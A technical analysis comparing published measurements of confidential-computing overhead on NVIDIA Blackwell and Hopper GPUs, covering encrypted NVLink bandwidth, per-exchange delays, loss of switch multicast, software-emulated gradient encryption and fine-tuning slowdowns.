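Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware for NVLink, so data doesn't need to go through the copy engines. According to a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the encryption runs at or near the full speed of the links.

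With encryption, someone who taps a link gets only ciphertext. The customer also no longer has to trust the switches with plaintext, so several customers can share them. The operator can divide a B300 server into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs, and Yin and Wang ran separate confidential VMs at the same time on different GPUs in one such server.

The operator still controls Fabric Manager, the software that sets up these groups and decides how the switches route traffic. Yin and Wang point out that attestation doesn't cover this software or the routes, so a customer can't check them. Encryption should limit the damage, because data sent to the wrong GPU would arrive as ciphertext, but the operator could still delay or block the data.

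### The loss of bandwidth

Two teams have compared NVLink speeds with CC on and off. Asad and Grunseid tested four B200s, while Verma and Drean tested B300s and H200s. The table includes two NCCL operations, all-reduce and all-to-all. In all-to-all, every GPU sends different data to every other GPU.

| Source | Test | Bandwidth lost | Link slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, copies by the copy engines | 11–12% | 1.12–1.14× |
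| Asad and Grunseid | B200, copies by the GPU's cores | 18% | 1.22× |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, NCCL all-to-all | 13% | 1.15× |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, NCCL all-reduce | 16% | 1.19× |
| Verma and Drean | B300, large transfers | 11% | 1.12× |
| Verma and Drean | Hopper, large transfers | 6% | 1.06× |

Asad and Grunseid report a 10 percent loss for both NCCL operations, but the speeds they list show larger losses. All-reduce fell from 185 to 156 GB/s, about 16 percent, and all-to-all fell from 149 to 130 GB/s, about 13 percent. They attribute the 10 percent figure to NCCL overlapping parts of each transfer, which hides some of the overhead. But NCCL mostly moves data with the GPU's cores, and copies made that way lost 18 percent. The all-reduce loss is close to that, so there is little difference for overlap to explain.

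The two NCCL tests also ran slowly with CC off. A B200 can send 900 GB/s over NVLink, about five times the speed of the all-reduce. NVIDIA's test program prints an average over messages of all sizes, and small messages lower it. If Asad and Grunseid reported that average, the 16 percent combines lower bandwidth with a fixed delay per message. The speeds they give for plain copies reach 18,471 GB/s, which is far too high for one pair of GPUs. These are probably totals over all pairs, so only the percentages are useful.

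Hopper lost 6 percent of its bandwidth even though Protected PCIe doesn't encrypt NVLink. Verma and Drean don't explain this loss. If Blackwell has the same unexplained loss, encryption accounts for only about half of the B300's 11 percent loss.

### The fixed delay per exchange

CC also slows each exchange between GPUs, even when it carries little data. For messages of up to 1 MB, Verma and Drean found that CC added 10 to 15 µs per exchange on the B300 and 9 to 13 µs on Hopper. Asad and Grunseid measured a short write from one B200 to another at 3.7 µs with CC off and 14.5 µs with CC on, an increase of 10.8 µs.

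Link encryption can't cause the delay on Hopper, because the data crosses NVLink in plaintext. Blackwell's delay is nearly the same, so encryption probably contributes little there either. A shared cause is more likely than separate causes that happen to add similar amounts of time. Verma and Drean suspect extra work in the GPU's security firmware, which they can't inspect because it is closed source.

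Slow kernel launches could also explain the delay. A program normally starts each exchange by launching a kernel, and CC adds at least 12 µs to a launch on a B200. If the delay per exchange is just this launch delay, adding both to an estimate of a training step's duration would count the same time twice.

One of Asad and Grunseid's serving tests supports this explanation. They split MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model, across eight B200s with tensor parallelism and used CUDA graphs to avoid most launches. With a single request, each token took about 5.8 ms with CC off. If the model has 60 layers with two sums each, an extra 10 µs per sum would add 1.2 ms per token, or 21 percent. Instead, throughput was about 2 percent higher with CC on, a difference within the noise they report.

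The test suggests that software can avoid most of the delay, which Verma and Drean expected to be difficult. It doesn't prove that launches cause the delay, because the program also replaced NCCL's all-reduce with its own.

The fixed delay matters less as messages get larger. Suppose eight GPUs add up the results of a layer for 8,192 tokens, with 8,192 two-byte numbers per token. Each GPU holds 134 MB and sends 1.75 times as much, or 235 MB. At an assumed 700 GB/s, this takes 335 µs with CC off. With CC on and 89 percent of that bandwidth, it takes 41 µs longer, which is about three times the fixed delay. For an 80-layer model with 320 such sums, the lower bandwidth adds about 13 ms for each portion of the batch, and the fixed delay adds 3 to 5 ms.

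Serving a model involves much smaller messages. If the same model produces one token for each of 32 users, a GPU sends less than 1 MB per sum. The lower bandwidth then adds only about 0.2 µs, while the fixed delay is still 10 to 15 µs unless the software avoids it. This delay can therefore cause a high overhead between GPUs in serving benchmarks, even though it hardly affects large training jobs.

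### Multicast and sums inside the switch

With multicast, a GPU sends a message once and the NVSwitch chips copy it to the other GPUs in a group. An all-reduce can combine multicast with the switches' ability to add up numbers from every GPU. Each of eight GPUs gets the total for its eighth of the data from the switches, then multicasts that total to the rest.

With multicast, each GPU sends its data to the switches once, plus a finished chunk one-eighth that size. The total is 1.125 times its data, compared with 1.75 times for the ring method. For the 8-billion-weight model, each GPU sends 18 GB of gradients instead of 28 GB. If bandwidth is the only limit, losing multicast makes the sum take 1.56 times as long, a larger slowdown than any in the table above.

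A switch can't sum encrypted numbers because it can't read them. It could in principle copy an encrypted message without reading it, but every receiver would need the same key and message count as the sender. Both teams report that confidential computing blocks multicast altogether on Blackwell.

Verma and Drean write that Hopper keeps multicast because its switches are inside the trust boundary, and they give this as part of the reason CC slows Hopper less than Blackwell. NVIDIA's documentation contradicts the claim about multicast. Its August 2025 release notes list the multicast functions as unsupported in Protected PCIe, and its November 2025 operations guide says the functions return a "not supported" error in that mode. Verma and Drean used a newer driver than the one in the release notes, which may support multicast, but they report no test of multicast on Hopper.

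The documentation is the better evidence, so Hopper probably loses multicast too. Hopper's switches handle plaintext, so encryption can't be the reason. The limit may be in NVIDIA's software, in which case an update could remove it.

Nobody has separately measured the effect of losing multicast under CC. Asad and Grunseid's all-reduce test might include that effect, if their run with CC off used multicast. With four GPUs, losing multicast would make an all-reduce take up to 1.2 times as long, enough to explain the whole slowdown they measured. But all-to-all slowed by almost as much, and multicast does little for it, so the other effects of CC probably account for most of the all-reduce slowdown.

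Programmers can recover part of the loss. Some GPU functions combine an all-reduce with the next step of the model and use multicast for only part of the job. Without multicast, the program may switch to slower, separate functions. NVIDIA changed SGLang so that one of the combined functions uses ordinary shared GPU memory instead of multicast. That function then runs under CC, although the GPUs still have to do the additions.

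NVIDIA's figure of up to 98 percent of normal performance may leave out some of this loss. For the test's baseline, with CC off, NVIDIA ran SGLang without symmetric memory, an option that lets NCCL use faster methods, some of them based on multicast. An owner who normally uses this option could lose more performance by turning on CC than the test shows.

### How the type of parallelism changes the overhead

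Asad and Grunseid point out that lower bandwidth has a limited effect on a whole job because it slows only communication. With a link slowdown of 1.22×, a step that spends 20 percent of its time on exposed communication takes 4.4 percent longer. Even a job that did nothing but communicate would take only 22 percent longer. An overhead above 22 percent on a Blackwell server must come partly from something else, such as slow launches, blocked copies or the loss of multicast.

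Splitting a model across more GPUs tends to raise the overhead. Verma and Drean served Kimi K2.6, a large mixture-of-experts model, on B300s with unmodified vLLM. With one request at a time, four GPUs kept 59 percent of their normal throughput and eight kept 46 percent. With 128 at a time, they kept 73 and 68 percent.

They attribute the difference to more exchanges per token, but tensor parallelism needs two sums per layer in the forward pass whether it runs on four GPUs or eight. A better explanation is that each GPU does half as much arithmetic with eight GPUs as with four, so fixed delays make up more of the total time. Asad and Grunseid saw the same pattern with much lower overheads. For MiniMax-M2.7 on B200s with adapted software, they measured losses of about 1.5 percent on four GPUs and 3 percent on eight.

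In serving tests, the performance loss with tensor parallelism rose from 9.0 to 14.5 percent as prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With only data and expert parallelism, it fell from 11.1 to 1.9 percent over the same range. This fits how the methods communicate, because tensor parallelism has to add up results across GPUs for every prompt token at every layer.

The two tests differed in model and number of GPUs (four versus eight) as well as in type of parallelism, which was presented as the only difference. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that tensor parallelism itself caused the higher overhead.

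Another of their results casts doubt on their explanation that most of the loss in serving comes from the large encrypted sums that occur while the model reads a prompt. With tensor parallelism on eight GPUs, throughput fell by 14.4 percent for prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 256, but did not fall measurably for prompts of 32,768 tokens and answers of 2,048. The second workload had four times as many prompt tokens per answer token, so it should have lost more throughput if those sums were the main cause. Requests with short answers finish sooner, so new ones start more often, and part of the 14.4 percent loss may come from work the CPU does for each new request.

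## Data-parallel training with gradient transfers encrypted in software

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, by Jonghyun Lee and three colleagues at the University of Southern California, reports a training step that took 41.6 times as long as normal. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the isolated hardware that confidential computing relies on.) Lee's team trained models on H100s with data parallelism and encrypted every gradient that left a GPU. NVIDIA had not released drivers that could do this, so they wrote their own encryption software. Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell keeps more than 80 percent of its normal bandwidth, so it can't explain a slowdown this large.

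The measured slowdown depends on how often each GPU has to encrypt or decrypt data and how long each operation takes. The method the GPUs use to add up their gradients determines the number of operations. The time per operation depends on the software, and dedicated hardware can be much faster.

### Ring all-reduce with three GPUs

Lee and colleagues assume that the GPUs sum their gradients with ring all-reduce, NCCL's default method for this kind of training. Suppose three GPUs each divide their gradients into chunks A, B and C. The table shows what happens to chunk A.

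| Round | What happens to chunk A | Encrypts | Decrypts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPU 1 sends its A to GPU 2, which adds its own A | GPU 1 | GPU 2 |
| 2 | GPU 2 sends the partial sum to GPU 3, which adds its own A and now has the total | GPU 2 | GPU 3 |
| 3 | GPU 3 sends the total to GPU 1 | GPU 3 | GPU 1 |
| 4 | GPU 1 sends the total on to GPU 2 | GPU 1 | GPU 2 |

Chunks B and C go around the ring at the same time, starting from GPU 2 and GPU 3, so each GPU encrypts one chunk and decrypts another in every round. The sender also computes a tag for each chunk, and the receiver checks it.

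In the first two rounds, the GPUs have to decrypt what they receive because they can't add encrypted numbers. In the last two rounds they only pass on finished totals, but each pair of GPUs shares its own secret, so GPU 1 still has to decrypt the total it received from GPU 3 and encrypt it again for GPU 2.

### The number of encryptions

With n GPUs, the ring takes n − 1 rounds to add up the chunks and another n − 1 to distribute the totals. Each GPU does one encryption and one decryption per round, so it performs 4 × (n − 1) operations per all-reduce. With three GPUs that is eight, as in the table.

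A training step usually involves many all-reduces, because PyTorch, the software library used in the study, divides the gradients into groups called buckets and sums each bucket separately. If there are k buckets:

encryptions and decryptions per GPU per step = 4 × k × (n − 1)

ResNet-50 has five all-reduces per step. On four GPUs, each GPU does 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 operations. GPT-2 XL, a language model with about 1.56 billion weights, has 142 all-reduces, so each GPU does 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations. (The paper also gives the number of all-reduces as 145, which would make it 1,740.)

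| Model | Examples per GPU | All-reduces per step | Operations per GPU, four GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 1,024 | 2 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 1,024 | 5 | 60 |
| BERT-Large | 128 | 38 | 456 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1 | 142 | 1,704 |

The number of all-reduces depends on the model size, not the batch size, because each weight has one gradient no matter how many examples the GPU processes.

### The measured slowdowns

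The latest version of the study covers six models: ResNet-50, ResNet-101, BERT-Base, BERT-Large, GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL. Lee and colleagues timed a training step for each model on two, four and eight GPUs, with and without encryption, keeping the batch size per GPU constant.

On four GPUs, the slowdown averaged 8.68× and was 41.6× for GPT-2 XL. On eight GPUs, the average was 16× and GPT-2 XL reached 81.8×, with encryption between GPUs taking 98.8 percent of the step. The paper calls 41.6× the maximum on four GPUs but also lists 42.4× for GPT-2 Large.

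The average of 8.68× is probably a geometric mean, the sixth root of the product of the six slowdowns. An arithmetic mean would be at least 14×, because the slowdowns of the two GPT-2 models alone add up to 84. If the mean is geometric, the other four models had a typical slowdown of about 3.9×, and the figures above 40× apply only to GPT-2.

An earlier version of the paper also tested GraphSAGE, which has only two all-reduces per step. Its slowdown on four GPUs was 1.85×. In the same version's tests on two GPUs, encryption took more than 93 percent of the time in a GPT-2 step, while arithmetic still took about half of the time in a ResNet step.

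These results closely track the number of operations. Going from two GPUs to four triples n − 1, and going to eight multiplies it by seven. With encryption on, GPT-2 steps took 2.9 times as long on four GPUs as on two, and 6.6 times as long on eight.

### Why small transfers backfire

Without encryption, dividing the gradients into many buckets helps because PyTorch starts an all-reduce as soon as a bucket is full, while the GPU is still computing the gradients of earlier layers. For GPT-2 XL with CC off, all-reduces accounted for at most 2.6 percent of backward-pass time.

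Encryption changes this because each operation in Lee and colleagues' software has a large fixed overhead. In their measurements, an 861 MB transfer took only 2.69 times as long to encrypt as a 44 MB transfer, though it was almost twenty times as large. If encryption time grows linearly with size, fixed overhead accounts for about 90 percent of the time for the 44 MB transfer. Sending the same gradients in 142 pieces incurs that overhead 142 times in every round of the ring.

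The increase in encryption time from two GPUs to eight also points to a fixed overhead per operation. With eight GPUs, each GPU performs seven times as many operations as with two but encrypts only 1.75 times as much data, because a larger ring splits each bucket into smaller chunks. If encryption time depended mainly on the amount of data, it would have risen about 1.75-fold. For GPT-2, it rose 6.6-fold, so each operation took almost as long on a small chunk as on a large one.

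The way their software computes tags may be part of the reason. The standard method processes a message one 16-byte block at a time, and each step needs the previous result, so it is poorly suited to a GPU. Lee and colleagues split each message into many shorter chains and processed them in parallel, a technique from their earlier study, *Fastrack*. A larger message then mostly needs more chains, which take little extra time as long as the GPU has free cores.

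The encryption software also runs on the same cores as the training arithmetic, so the two compete for those cores when they overlap. The backward pass can therefore hide less of the encryption time than it could if separate hardware did the encryption.

### Larger buckets

Raising PyTorch's bucket size setting reduces the number of all-reduces. GPT-2 XL's gradients take about 6.2 GB at four bytes each, so 400 MB buckets would cut the number from 142 to about 16. On four GPUs, each GPU would then do about 190 operations per step instead of 1,704.

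Lee and colleagues report that, with 400 MB buckets, GPT-2 XL training slowed by a factor of 1.62 on two GPUs and 3.03 on four. The extra time about tripled, from 62 to 203 percent of a normal step, which again matches the rise in n − 1.

Very large buckets also have a disadvantage, because an all-reduce can't start until its bucket is full, which leaves less of the backward pass to overlap with it. A single bucket for the whole model would need the fewest encryptions, but its all-reduce couldn't start until the backward pass had finished. The best size therefore depends on how the fixed overhead compares with the time available for overlap.

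The paper's figures for the improvement are inconsistent. It reports that tuning made training up to 7.31 times as fast, but reducing the slowdown from 41.6× to 3.03× would make it almost 14 times as fast. A 7.31-fold improvement would leave a slowdown of about 5.7×. The measurements of single transfers support the smaller improvement. GPT-2 XL's gradients need about seven transfers of 861 MB, each taking 2.69 times as long, so the encryption time falls about sevenfold. There is good evidence that larger buckets help, but the remaining slowdown may be greater than 3.03×.

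Either way, changing one setting removed most of the overhead without changing the encryption. The 41.6× result therefore depends on PyTorch's default settings as well as the encryption software.

### Tree all-reduce and fully sharded training

NCCL can also arrange GPUs in a tree. Each GPU adds its gradients to those of the GPUs below it and sends the result up, and the total travels back down. A tree normally suits large groups because the number of sequential steps grows more slowly than in a ring. Lee and colleagues found that with encryption, the tree took 1.81 times as long as the ring.

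A GPU in the middle of the tree does the most encryption and decryption. On the way up, it decrypts data from two GPUs and encrypts the sum for a third. On the way down, it decrypts the total once and encrypts it twice. It performs these six operations on the full amount of data, while a GPU in a ring of four performs 12 operations, each on a quarter of the data. The GPU in the tree therefore encrypts and decrypts twice as much data in total as a GPU in a ring of four, and about 1.7 times as much as one in a ring of eight.

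The measured 1.81× is close to those ratios, which suggests that the amount of data matters more than the ring results imply. The results would be more consistent if the tree sent its data in many small pieces, as communication libraries often do to keep all the links busy, because that would also raise the number of operations. In either case, the ring formula can't be used to compare the ring with other methods.

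The study also includes fully sharded training, where each GPU stores only part of the model's weights. The GPUs therefore exchange weights as well as gradients, which adds encrypted transfers. Lee and colleagues report a 21 percent increase in time for this method on two GPUs. They give no comparable result for larger groups, which would need more transfers.

### What the emulation can test

The researchers trained real models on real GPUs, but used their own code to emulate the encryption that NVIDIA's driver would have handled. This code used OpenSSL, a standard encryption library, on the CPU and CUDA functions they had written themselves on the GPU. When Verma and Drean reviewed earlier work, they found no other public analysis of confidential training or serving on several Hopper GPUs, and noted that this one relied on emulated drivers.

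This kind of emulation runs the real training program, so it reproduces the number, size and timing of transfers. But it can't show how fast NVIDIA's encryption would be, and the slowdown depends mostly on that speed.

Lee and colleagues compared their emulation with a real H100 running with CC on, using one GPU. In the latest version of the paper, they report differences of 13 to 16 percent for the ResNet models and 1.3 percent for BERT and GPT-2. In the earlier version, they reported an error of 1.1 percent, with a ResNet step taking 607 ms in the emulation and 601 ms on the real system.

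This comparison doesn't test the part of the emulation that causes the slowdown. A single GPU has no other GPU to send gradients to, so the only encrypted traffic is between CPU and GPU. GPT-2 hardly tests even that traffic, because its input for a step is more than 3,000 times smaller than the data GPUs exchange in multi-GPU training. The emulation would have come close to the actual time even if its encryption had been much too slow. ResNet moves far more input data, and in the latest version the emulation's error is largest for ResNet.

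NVIDIA's original plan for the H100 also differed from the emulation, because the GPU's encryption engines would have encrypted NVLink transfers instead of its arithmetic cores. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes this plan, in which encrypted data passes through bounce buffers in an unprotected part of GPU memory. The white paper warns that this reduces throughput but gives no figure.

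NVIDIA dropped that plan in Protected PCIe to improve performance. This is indirect evidence that even hardware encryption was slow enough on Hopper to be a problem. It supports the direction of the effect that Lee and colleagues reported, but not its size.

In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes listed only the single-GPU mode and Protected PCIe for the H100. Neither mode encrypts gradients on NVLink, so someone who rents an H100 server and turns on either one would not see the slowdown measured in the study.

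### One sentence per GPU

The highest slowdowns also depend on an unusual training job. Each GPU processed 1,024 images per step for ResNet and 128 examples for BERT, but only one example for GPT-2. The examples came from CrowS-Pairs, a set of short sentences written to measure social bias in language models. In each GPT-2 step, a GPU did the arithmetic for one short sentence and then exchanged gradients for more than a billion weights.

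The paper attributes the batch size of one to limited GPU memory. This is surprising because, with the Adam optimizer and four bytes per number, GPT-2 XL's weights, gradients and optimizer data would take up only about 25 GB. An H100 has 80 GB, which should leave room for a batch of many short sentences.

Even if memory is short, a program can process several batches in a row and add up the gradients on each GPU before exchanging them. This technique, called gradient accumulation, is common in the training of large models. A rough calculation shows how much it could matter here. If a normal GPT-2 XL step takes one unit of time on four GPUs, a slowdown of 41.6× means that encryption adds 40.6 units. With 32 sentences processed one after another, the arithmetic takes about 32 units and the encryption still takes 40.6:

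slowdown = (32 + 40.6)/32 ≈ 2.3×

With the reported result for 400 MB buckets, encryption adds only 2.03 units, and the slowdown falls to about 1.06×. Both calculations assume that none of the encryption overlaps with the extra arithmetic. The same slow software could therefore produce a slowdown of 42× or about 1.06× on the same model, depending on two settings unrelated to security.

The study set out to measure communication overhead, so its choice of batch size doesn't invalidate it. But because of that choice, the 41.6× slowdown is not a reasonable estimate for training a language model, even with encryption in software. The slowdown of roughly 4× for the BERT and ResNet models is more informative because those GPUs had more arithmetic to do.

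### The stricter attacker model

Lee and colleagues respond to the objection that Protected PCIe avoids the overhead. They assume an attacker can probe the physical connections inside the server, so they trust only the CPU and GPU packages, not the links between them. They also object that Protected PCIe works only with all eight GPUs in a server, while many research groups can afford only a few.

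Both points are fair. On Hopper, a customer who wants two or four GPUs in one confidential VM has no supported option at all.

But the response defends encrypting the links without showing that encryption has to be as slow as it was in the emulation. Blackwell's encrypted NVLink, which also works with two or four GPUs, meets most of the stricter requirement without running encryption on the arithmetic cores. Measured slowdowns for training on eight-GPU Blackwell and Hopper servers are about 1.1× to 1.5×.

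The study is still relevant to anyone who wants stronger protection than Protected PCIe on Hopper GPUs they already own. They could encrypt gradients in software before sending them over NVLink, but the results suggest this would be impractical with default settings. With large buckets and large batches, it might be tolerable for data parallelism, but it would probably be much worse for tensor parallelism, which can hide little of its communication.

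### Whether the count matters with hardware encryption

With hardware encryption, a GPU in a ring still needs plaintext to add its own numbers, so the data is still encrypted and decrypted once per round, and the number of operations is still 4 × k × (n − 1). Hardware encryption changes only the time that each operation adds.

The study's figures allow a rough estimate of that time in the emulation. The earlier version reports 187 ms for a GPT-2 step on one real H100 with CC on. If a GPT-2 XL step takes about that long on four GPUs without encryption, a 41.6× slowdown adds about 7.6 seconds per step. Dividing the added time by 1,704 operations gives about 4.5 ms each, or 9 ms for a round with one encryption and one decryption.

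Verma and Drean measured a delay of 10 to 15 µs per exchange on Blackwell. That is at least 600 times smaller than 9 ms, and most of it probably doesn't come from encryption.

Each training step of GPT-2 XL on eight GPUs has 142 all-reduces of 14 rounds each, or 1,988 rounds. If every round took 15 µs longer, the step would take about 30 ms longer. That estimate is probably too high, because NCCL normally runs all the rounds of an all-reduce in a single kernel. If the delay comes from launching the kernel, it occurs once per all-reduce and adds only about 2 ms per step.

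Lower bandwidth adds a similar amount. Each GPU sends 1.75 times its 6.2 GB of gradients, or about 10.9 GB, which takes 16 ms at an assumed 700 GB/s. Losing 11 to 18 percent of that bandwidth adds 2 to 3 ms. If the unprotected job used multicast, losing it could add about 6 ms more.

| Source of extra time, GPT-2 XL on eight GPUs | Emulation in software | Estimate for Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed delays | Not separated | 2–30 ms |
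| Lower bandwidth | Not separated | 2–3 ms |
| Loss of multicast | None | 0–6 ms |
| Total | About 15,000 ms | About 4–39 ms |

The Blackwell column is an estimate from tests of single operations, and nobody has measured this job on Blackwell. The estimate is very uncertain, but even its highest value is almost 400 times lower than the emulated result. Much of the extra time could also overlap with the backward pass.

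If the fixed delay applies once per all-reduce, the overhead on Blackwell would still grow with the number of buckets, k, but no longer in proportion to n − 1. The other part of the overhead depends on the amount of data each GPU sends, which never exceeds twice the size of its gradients. Adding GPUs inside a server would therefore raise the overhead much less than it does in the emulation. Timing the same all-reduce on two, four and eight Blackwell GPUs with CC on and off would test this directly.

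The advice to use larger buckets also becomes much less useful. Going from 142 all-reduces to 16 would save about 2 ms per step if each all-reduce incurs the fixed delay once. But larger buckets start communicating later, which could easily add more than the 2 ms saved.

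## Training measured on eight-GPU servers

Two teams measured training on real GPUs with NVIDIA's own drivers and found that steps took 11 to 48 percent longer with confidential computing on. Verma and Drean fine-tuned Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B, and Asad and Grunseid trained two in-house models. Every job used all eight GPUs in one server.

| Source | Job | GPUs | Slowdown | Throughput loss |
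|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | H200 | 1.48× | 32% |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | H200 | 1.22× | 18% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | B300 | 1.42× | 30% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | B300 | 1.27× | 21% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41-billion-weight dense model, bf16 | B200 | 1.13× | 12% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41-billion-weight dense model, FP8 | B200 | 1.24× | 19% |
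| Asad and Grunseid | 43-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model | B200 | 1.11× | 10% |

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. The formats bf16 and FP8 store each number in two bytes and one byte.

These results come from few runs. Verma and Drean ran each job once with confidential computing (CC) on and once with it off, and took the median speed, typically over 80 to 100 steps. The median removes variation between steps but not between runs. Asad and Grunseid don't say how many times they ran each training job. They found that an earlier job can leave a GPU in a bad state. In one early test, this made the overhead appear to be 16 percent when it was actually 2 percent. They restarted the machine before each published measurement, while Verma and Drean don't mention restarts.

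Small differences in the table, such as the 3 points between the two full fine-tuning jobs, therefore mean little. Noise is much less likely to explain the 14-point difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning on Gemma.

Both teams switched the CPU's and GPU's protections together, so the CPU side's share of the loss is unknown. That share could matter in training, where the CPU prepares each batch and issues thousands of commands per step. Both teams' employers have an interest in low overhead figures. Asad and Grunseid's headline range for training, 10 to 13 percent, leaves out their FP8 result of 24 percent.

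### Why LoRA loses more than full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning trains all of a model's weights, while LoRA freezes them and trains small matrices added alongside. A weight matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 has 67 million weights. LoRA might add a matrix of 8,192 by 16 and another of 16 by 8,192, which together have about 262,000 weights, or 0.4 percent as many.

LoRA removes about a third of the arithmetic in full fine-tuning, which needs three multiplications of about the same size for each weight matrix. One computes the layer's output in the forward pass. In the backward pass, another sends the error back to the previous layer, and the third computes the matrix's gradients. LoRA still does the first two, but it computes gradients only for the small matrices it adds.

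The CPU's work doesn't shrink in the same way, because the CPU still launches kernels for every layer, plus a few more for the added matrices. Verma and Drean conclude that LoRA loses more because CC adds similar delays to a step with less work.

A simple calculation can test this explanation. Suppose CC adds the same number of seconds to both kinds of step, and a LoRA step normally takes two-thirds as long as a full one. The slowdowns for full fine-tuning then predict the slowdowns for LoRA:

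| Model | Full fine-tuning, measured | LoRA, predicted | LoRA, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.27× | 1.40× | 1.42× |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.22× | 1.33× | 1.48× |

The prediction is very close for Llama but too low for Gemma. Gemma's LoRA step may have been less than two-thirds as long as its full step, or the extra launches for the small matrices may have added to the delay. Verma and Drean published no step times, so it is unclear from their data which explanation is correct.

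The assumed ratio of two-thirds may also be too low. In NVIDIA's tests of Llama 3 8B on eight Blackwell GPUs, each GPU processed 44,281 tokens per second with LoRA and 33,437 with full fine-tuning, so a LoRA step took about 76 percent as long as a full one. With that ratio, the predicted slowdowns fall to 1.35× for Llama 3.3 and 1.29× for Gemma, which leaves more of the LoRA overhead unexplained.

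LoRA is probably still the faster choice with CC on. If a full Gemma step takes 100 seconds with CC off and a LoRA step takes 67, CC raises them to about 122 and 99 seconds.

### How little arithmetic a fine-tuning step can contain

Slower links between GPUs cannot fully explain the fine-tuning slowdowns. On Hopper, Verma and Drean measured a link slowdown of 1.06× for large transfers, so even a job that did nothing but communicate would take only about 6 percent longer. Their Gemma jobs on H200s took 22 and 48 percent longer. On the B300, the link slowdown was 1.12×, and the Llama jobs took 27 and 42 percent longer.

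The loss of multicast probably doesn't explain the gap for Gemma. NVIDIA's guide to fine-tuning Gemma with NeMo AutoModel, the software Verma and Drean used, uses fully sharded training. Each GPU has to receive the seven-eighths of the weights that it doesn't store, whether or not the switches can copy messages, so multicast saves little time. Verma and Drean ran a recipe with a different dataset from the guide's, but it probably divides the model in the same way, because NVIDIA lists separate Gemma recipes for tensor parallelism and they didn't use those.

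Most of the slowdown on Gemma must therefore come from fixed delays and CPU work. These can dominate only if the GPUs are lightly loaded, as NVIDIA's figures suggest they were.

In the guide, each GPU handles one scanned receipt per step and processes about 440 tokens per second. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so each GPU performs about 82 trillion operations per second when training a 31-billion-weight model at this speed. Asad and Grunseid's dense model ran at 627 trillion operations per second per GPU with CC off. Their B200s are only two to three times as fast as H200s, so most of the difference arises because the GPUs in the fine-tuning job spent little of their time doing arithmetic.

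NVIDIA's *Performance Summary* gives a similar example for full fine-tuning of Qwen3.8-27B on eight H100s, using MedPix, a dataset of medical images with text. Each step takes 1.73 seconds and covers about 3,200 tokens, or 400 per GPU. Processing 400 tokens takes about 65 trillion operations, which an H100 can do in roughly 0.1 seconds. The other 1.6 seconds are spent exchanging and updating weights, preparing images and waiting for the CPU.

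The argument that confidential training has low overhead assumes that a training step is mostly arithmetic, or that its communication overlaps with arithmetic. Fine-tuning with one example per GPU meets neither condition, even with CC off. Verma and Drean name the recipes they ran but not the batch sizes, so they may have given each GPU more work than NVIDIA's examples do. If they kept the default settings, losses of 18 to 32 percent are unsurprising and are weak evidence of the overhead in jobs that keep the GPUs busy.

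### Whether encrypted traffic explains the B200 results

Asad and Grunseid used Megatron-core, NVIDIA's library for training large models, and split the dense model across all eight GPUs with tensor parallelism. Based on the reported speed and step time, each step covered about 280,000 tokens, almost 90 times as many as in the Qwen example, so their GPUs had far more work per step.

| Job | CC off | CC on | Added time |
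|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, bf16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 1.85 s |
| Dense model, FP8 | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 3.5 s |
| Mixture-of-experts model | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 0.24 s |

They attribute the whole overhead to encrypted communication between GPUs, which consists of the sums in tensor parallelism and the token exchanges between experts. Their evidence is indirect, because CC disables the tools that would show how long each GPU kernel takes. They report that GPU utilization was the same with CC on and off, but the GPUs drew less power with CC on. Utilization normally counts a GPU as busy while it waits for data inside a communication kernel. The two readings are therefore consistent with a job that spends more time communicating, and they make long idle gaps between kernels a less likely explanation.

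The FP8 result contradicts the claim that encrypting traffic between GPUs is the only cause of the overhead. Asad and Grunseid say FP8 doesn't affect that traffic, and the two dense jobs did almost exactly the same amount of arithmetic per step. If encryption caused all the overhead, CC should have added about 1.85 seconds to each job. It added 3.5 seconds to the FP8 job, so at least 1.65 seconds must come from something else.

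The size of the FP8 slowdown, 1.24×, supports the same conclusion because it exceeds both the highest link slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured on the B200 (1.22×) and the all-reduce slowdown (1.19×). They don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their measurements.

Lower bandwidth can't easily explain the bf16 result either. With a link slowdown of 1.19×, an extra 1.85 seconds would require 9.7 seconds of exposed communication in a 13.95-second step. The remaining 4.2 seconds would be too short for the arithmetic, which would have to run at about 2,080 trillion operations per second, while Yin and Wang measured 1,574 trillion on a B300 running only large multiplications.

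The loss of multicast is a more plausible cause. The paper doesn't give the dense model's shape, but 50 layers with 8,192 numbers per token would be typical for its size. The sums for 280,000 tokens would then take about 2.3 seconds per step without multicast, at an assumed 700 GB/s. If the job used multicast with CC off, they would have taken about 1.5 seconds.

| Possible cause, bf16 dense model | Estimated extra time |
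|---|---|
| Lower bandwidth | 0.3–0.5 s |
| Loss of multicast | 0–0.8 s |
| Fixed delay per sum | About 0.1 s |
| Total | 0.4–1.4 s |
| Measured | 1.85 s |

These are rough estimates that depend on the assumed shape, and Asad and Grunseid don't say whether their CC-off run used multicast. If it did, communication would account for most of the bf16 overhead, but much of that would come from losing multicast in the switches rather than from encryption. The rest of the bf16 overhead could come from slow launches or from the slower GPU memory that Yin and Wang measured.

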